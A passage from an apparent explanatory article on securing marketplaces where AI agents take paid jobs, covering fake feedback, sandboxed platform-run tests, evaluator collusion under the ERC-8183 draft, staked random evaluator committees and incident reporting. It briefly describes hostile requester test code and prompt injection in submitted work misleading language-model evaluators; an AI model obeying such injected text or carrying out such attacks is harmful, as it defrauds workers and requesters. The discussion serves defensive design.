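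Accepting feedback only from parties to a paid job would make fake feedback more expensive. An attacker could still hire its own workers, but would pay the platform's fee on each job. At Claw Earn's 10% fee, a hundred fake jobs worth 5 USDC each would cost 50 USDC in fees.

Even accurate job records may not reveal a hostile requester. The ERC-8183 draft suggests counting completed jobs in the worker's favour and recording rejected jobs as a negative or neutral signal. If a requester steals from a worker and then rejects the work, the worker's reputation may suffer while the requester's is unaffected. Workers need a separate record of how requesters behave, including unpaid work and confirmed attacks.

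### Running tests on the platform's machines

The marketplace could run the date parser's tests in its own sandbox. The worker would upload a patch and receive the result, so the requester's test code would never run in the same environment as the worker's token or wallet. The marketplace could return only the number of tests passed and a few fixed error codes, to keep text in a failing test from reaching the model.

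The worker would then have less information to find the fault with, and might still have to run the requester's parser itself. The platform would also become a more attractive target, because one escape from its sandbox could expose many customers' jobs. The platform would have to isolate each job and keep payment keys on other machines.

Platform-run tests could also protect the worker's pay. If the two sides agree on the tests before the requester funds the job, and a pass automatically releases the escrow, the requester can't simply reject a working repair. The market would need to store a fixed copy of the tests so the requester couldn't change them later. But a pass doesn't show that the patch is safe, so the requester would still have to review it.

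### Who checks the evaluator?

According to the ERC-8183 draft's own security notes, a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily. Because there is no dispute process, the worker has no remedy if the requester is also the evaluator and rejects a sound patch.

A worker can also defraud a requester. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread describes a single party that controls both the worker's address and the evaluator's. If the requester names that evaluator, the party can submit useless work, approve it and collect the escrow. The blockchain would show a normal completed job. A contract can check that the two addresses differ, but not that different people control them.

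Another participant in the thread built a version that chooses evaluators at random from a pool. Evaluators put down a stake, become eligible about 24 hours later, and can lose the stake for bad decisions. The builder reported a complete run on a test network, which shows that the software works. The stakes in that run were free tokens, so it didn't test whether stakes would deter fraud.

The builder argues that random selection stops requesters from evaluating their own jobs. It makes this harder, but a requester could join the pool under another address. Someone with a share *x* of the total stake would control the evaluator for roughly that share of jobs. With three randomly chosen evaluators and a majority vote, the chance of controlling the result would be about

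3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³

At *x* = 10%, this is 2.8% instead of 10%. Mao and colleagues also recommend random committees, along with stakes and monitoring for unusual approval patterns. Three evaluators cost more than one, which matters on a 40 USDC job. If all three use the same language model, one prompt injection in the submitted work might mislead them all.

Someone has to decide that an evaluator was dishonest before its stake can be taken away. Participants in the thread proposed an independent arbitrator to review disputed decisions and, separately, a scheme to compensate victims from locked funds. Either could help the example worker, but the arbitrator would need to see the patch, the acceptance criteria and the test results. The escrow or compensation fund would also need to hold money until the review ended.

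### Reporting incidents

None of the markets described earlier appears to publish a procedure for reporting hostile jobs. A useful report would include the job number, the full job text, the worker's log and any suspicious transaction. The market could then hide the job, suspend the requester and warn other workers that have accepted jobs from the same account. It could also detect repeated small charges, such as the same 3 USDC fee reported by fifty operators, that a single operator might ignore.

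Reports can be false too, since a worker might accuse a requester to avoid a bad rating for poor work. Before seizing a deposit or banning an account, the market should try to reproduce the attack in a sandbox and let the requester respond. It can suspend the job in the meantime, since a delay harms an honest requester much less than a wrongful ban.

Operators may hesitate to send logs that contain private code or credentials, so the market should let them remove secrets and submit reports confidentially. To check their own jobs for the same attack, other markets need only the account addresses, package names and web addresses involved.
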